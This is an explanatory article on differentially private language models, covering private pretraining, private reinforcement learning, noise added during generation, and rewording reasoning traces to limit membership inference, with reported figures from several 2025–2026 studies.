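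Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that language models trained with differential privacy tend to state falsehoods in place of the facts they failed to learn. The researchers had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 39.5% of the science claims made by VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma had probably trained on those Wikipedia articles, all of which are newer than GPT-2.

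They also trained a small GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them, even after 900 appearances in total. Those thresholds don't transfer directly to VaultGemma, which learned some facts at ε = 2 because it trained on vastly more data, making each sequence easier to hide.

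### Why there is no large private model

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy from the start. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example in September 2026. Google's team has since turned to helping others fine-tune models privately, which Sinha, McKenna and colleagues discuss in their talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026).

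Making the model bigger doesn't necessarily help. VaultGemma's design is based on experiments in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). According to Sinha and McKenna, the main practical lesson is to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) explains part of the reason. An example's gradient pushes a layer of weights in only a few directions, while the noise pushes it in all of them. If the developer keeps the overall size of each update suitable for the layer, the useful part shrinks with the square root of the layer's width, so a layer four times as wide learns half as much from each update. The paper derives settings that compensate for this, but its tests on language models used GPT-2.

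VaultGemma is not a reasoning model either. Google limited its context to 1,024 tokens, partly to allow larger batches, and a reasoning trace can be many times longer.

### Private reinforcement learning

An approach that takes less compute is to start with an ordinary model and add noise only when training it further on confidential data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the original training data remains unprotected. The approach still makes sense for a hospital that wants to protect its patients' records and didn't train the original model.

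A model trained with differential privacy doesn't always learn much from its training data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles that included AI topics newer than the model. Fine-tuning without noise raised the share of supported claims on those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With noise, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below the share before fine-tuning.

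Zhao and colleagues applied DP-SGD to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and describe their differential privacy guarantee as the first for this kind of training. Their model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and they combined all eight into one gradient before clipping it. This works because the weight given to each attempt depends only on attempts at the same problem. If they had clipped the attempts separately, removing one problem could have changed the total by eight times the clipping limit, and they would have needed eight times as much noise.

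They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on about 7,000 problems from each of three collections, at ε = 8:

| Test | Before training | With privacy | Share of the ordinary gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.1% | 51.6% | 85% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.7% | 74.3% | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 66.8% | 71.5% | 45% |

In a control run with the same noise but no rewards, the scores barely changed, so the gains came from the rewards. The gains were modest, and about half of the improvement on MATH came from putting answers in the required format. On problems the model had already answered in that format, its accuracy didn't improve. The experiment shows that a model can learn from rewards despite the noise, but it is weak evidence that a model can learn to reason better this way.

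A budget of ε = 8 is also too large to limit a membership test with 5% false positives. Tightening ε to 1 would limit such a test, but it lowered accuracy on MATH by about 0.6 percentage points, and by 1.2 at most, out of a total gain of only 2.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues didn't run a membership attack on the private model. Their training used each problem fewer than two times on average, whereas the models that Liu and colleagues attacked were trained on each one about 60 times, so there may have been little to detect even without the noise. The guarantee also covers only this last stage of training. If Qwen's original training data already contained a problem, the model's traces could still reveal that.

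### Noise while the model writes

A developer can instead train models in the ordinary way and add noise to their output, which is called private prediction. Users never see the weights, so only the output needs protection. In one common design, the developer trains each of several models on a separate share of the private data. To choose each token, the system combines these models' predictions and shifts them towards those of a public model that was not trained on the private data. One record can influence only one model, so it has little effect on the choice of token.

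When differential privacy is applied during generation, each token is a new release and uses some of the privacy budget. Under simple addition, a trace of 5,000 tokens uses 100 times as much as an answer of 50. To keep the total at ε = 2, the system could use 0.04 per token for the answer alone, but only 0.0004 per token for the trace alone. More careful accounting, which allows a small δ, can bring the factor of 100 closer to 10. But the total has to cover every token that an attacker can collect, including those from other traces. If the model is instead trained with differential privacy, generating more text does not add to the privacy loss.

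Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, measured how much accuracy is lost to privacy in PMixED, a system of the kind described above. They adapted a small GPT-2 to about 2,000 Wikipedia articles and set the privacy budget at about ε = 1. With 100 tokens to protect, PMixED kept at most 56% of the accuracy its private models had gained over the public one. With a million tokens, it kept 1% to 3%, so users were in effect getting the public model's output.

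For their own system, they trained 128 versions of the model, each on a random half of the articles, and secretly chose one as the real one. At each position, all the versions vote for a token. When the votes agree, as they did at about 83% of positions, the token gives no information about which version is real, so it needs no noise. When they disagree, the system adds noise to the real version's vote. The system kept about 98% of the possible gain for anything from 100 to a million tokens.

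The method gives a weaker guarantee than differential privacy. This guarantee, called PAC privacy, limits an attacker's average success when the training set is chosen at random in a stated way. Differential privacy holds for every possible dataset, including one in which Neil's letter is unlike all the others. Running 128 versions also took five times as long as running one, even with a base model of only 124 million weights.

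Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also show that a system can hide whether a phrase was in its training data and still reveal what the phrase says. They made every version whose data included a planted phrase complete it perfectly. Without noise, the output revealed almost every time whether the real version had trained on the phrase. With enough noise, the output no longer revealed this, but the system still produced the planted word about half the time, whichever version was real. If the word were a diagnosis, a reader would see it without being able to tell where it came from.

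Adding noise at generation can protect documents the model reads while answering, which private training cannot do. *InvisibleInk* (2025) and *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) describe methods that save privacy budget by protecting only what a private document adds to a public model's predictions, since the rest is general knowledge and grammar. A hospital assistant could use such a method for patients' records, although long traces would still use a lot of the budget.

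### Rewording the finished trace

The last option is to leave the model unchanged and rewrite its trace before anyone reads it. The rewriting program can be differentially private, but length is again a problem. *Profile-DP* (2026) describes two such programs, designed for personal text, which divide the total privacy budget equally among the tokens they write. If a 500-token version of a trace had a total of ε = 2, each token would get 0.004. Replacing the original trace with a completely different one could then change the probability of any token by only about 0.4%, so readers would learn almost nothing about the model's reasoning from the new version.

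Ordinary paraphrasing keeps a trace's meaning and offers no privacy guarantee. BlackSpectrum scores that meaning, so a faithful paraphrase should leave most of its signal in place. GPT-5 mini shows only rewritten traces. In an early test of the model on 200 book passages, *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* found that four of five simple measures still differed between members and non-members. The gaps were 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, and two of the four results were barely significant. The members were again older books, so the gaps may reflect the books' age rather than membership.

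The experiment by Liu and colleagues is better evidence because its members and non-members came from the same collection. Rewording the answers removed much of the signal their attack relied on, but an attack designed for reworded text might recover some of it.

Paraphrasing may work better before training than after it. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) tests models fine-tuned on reworded documents. When fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, membership tests on the original documents did almost no better than guessing after the strongest rewording. The tests remained more accurate when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. A hospital could reword its patients' letters before training, but a model trained on the new versions could still learn the diagnoses in them.
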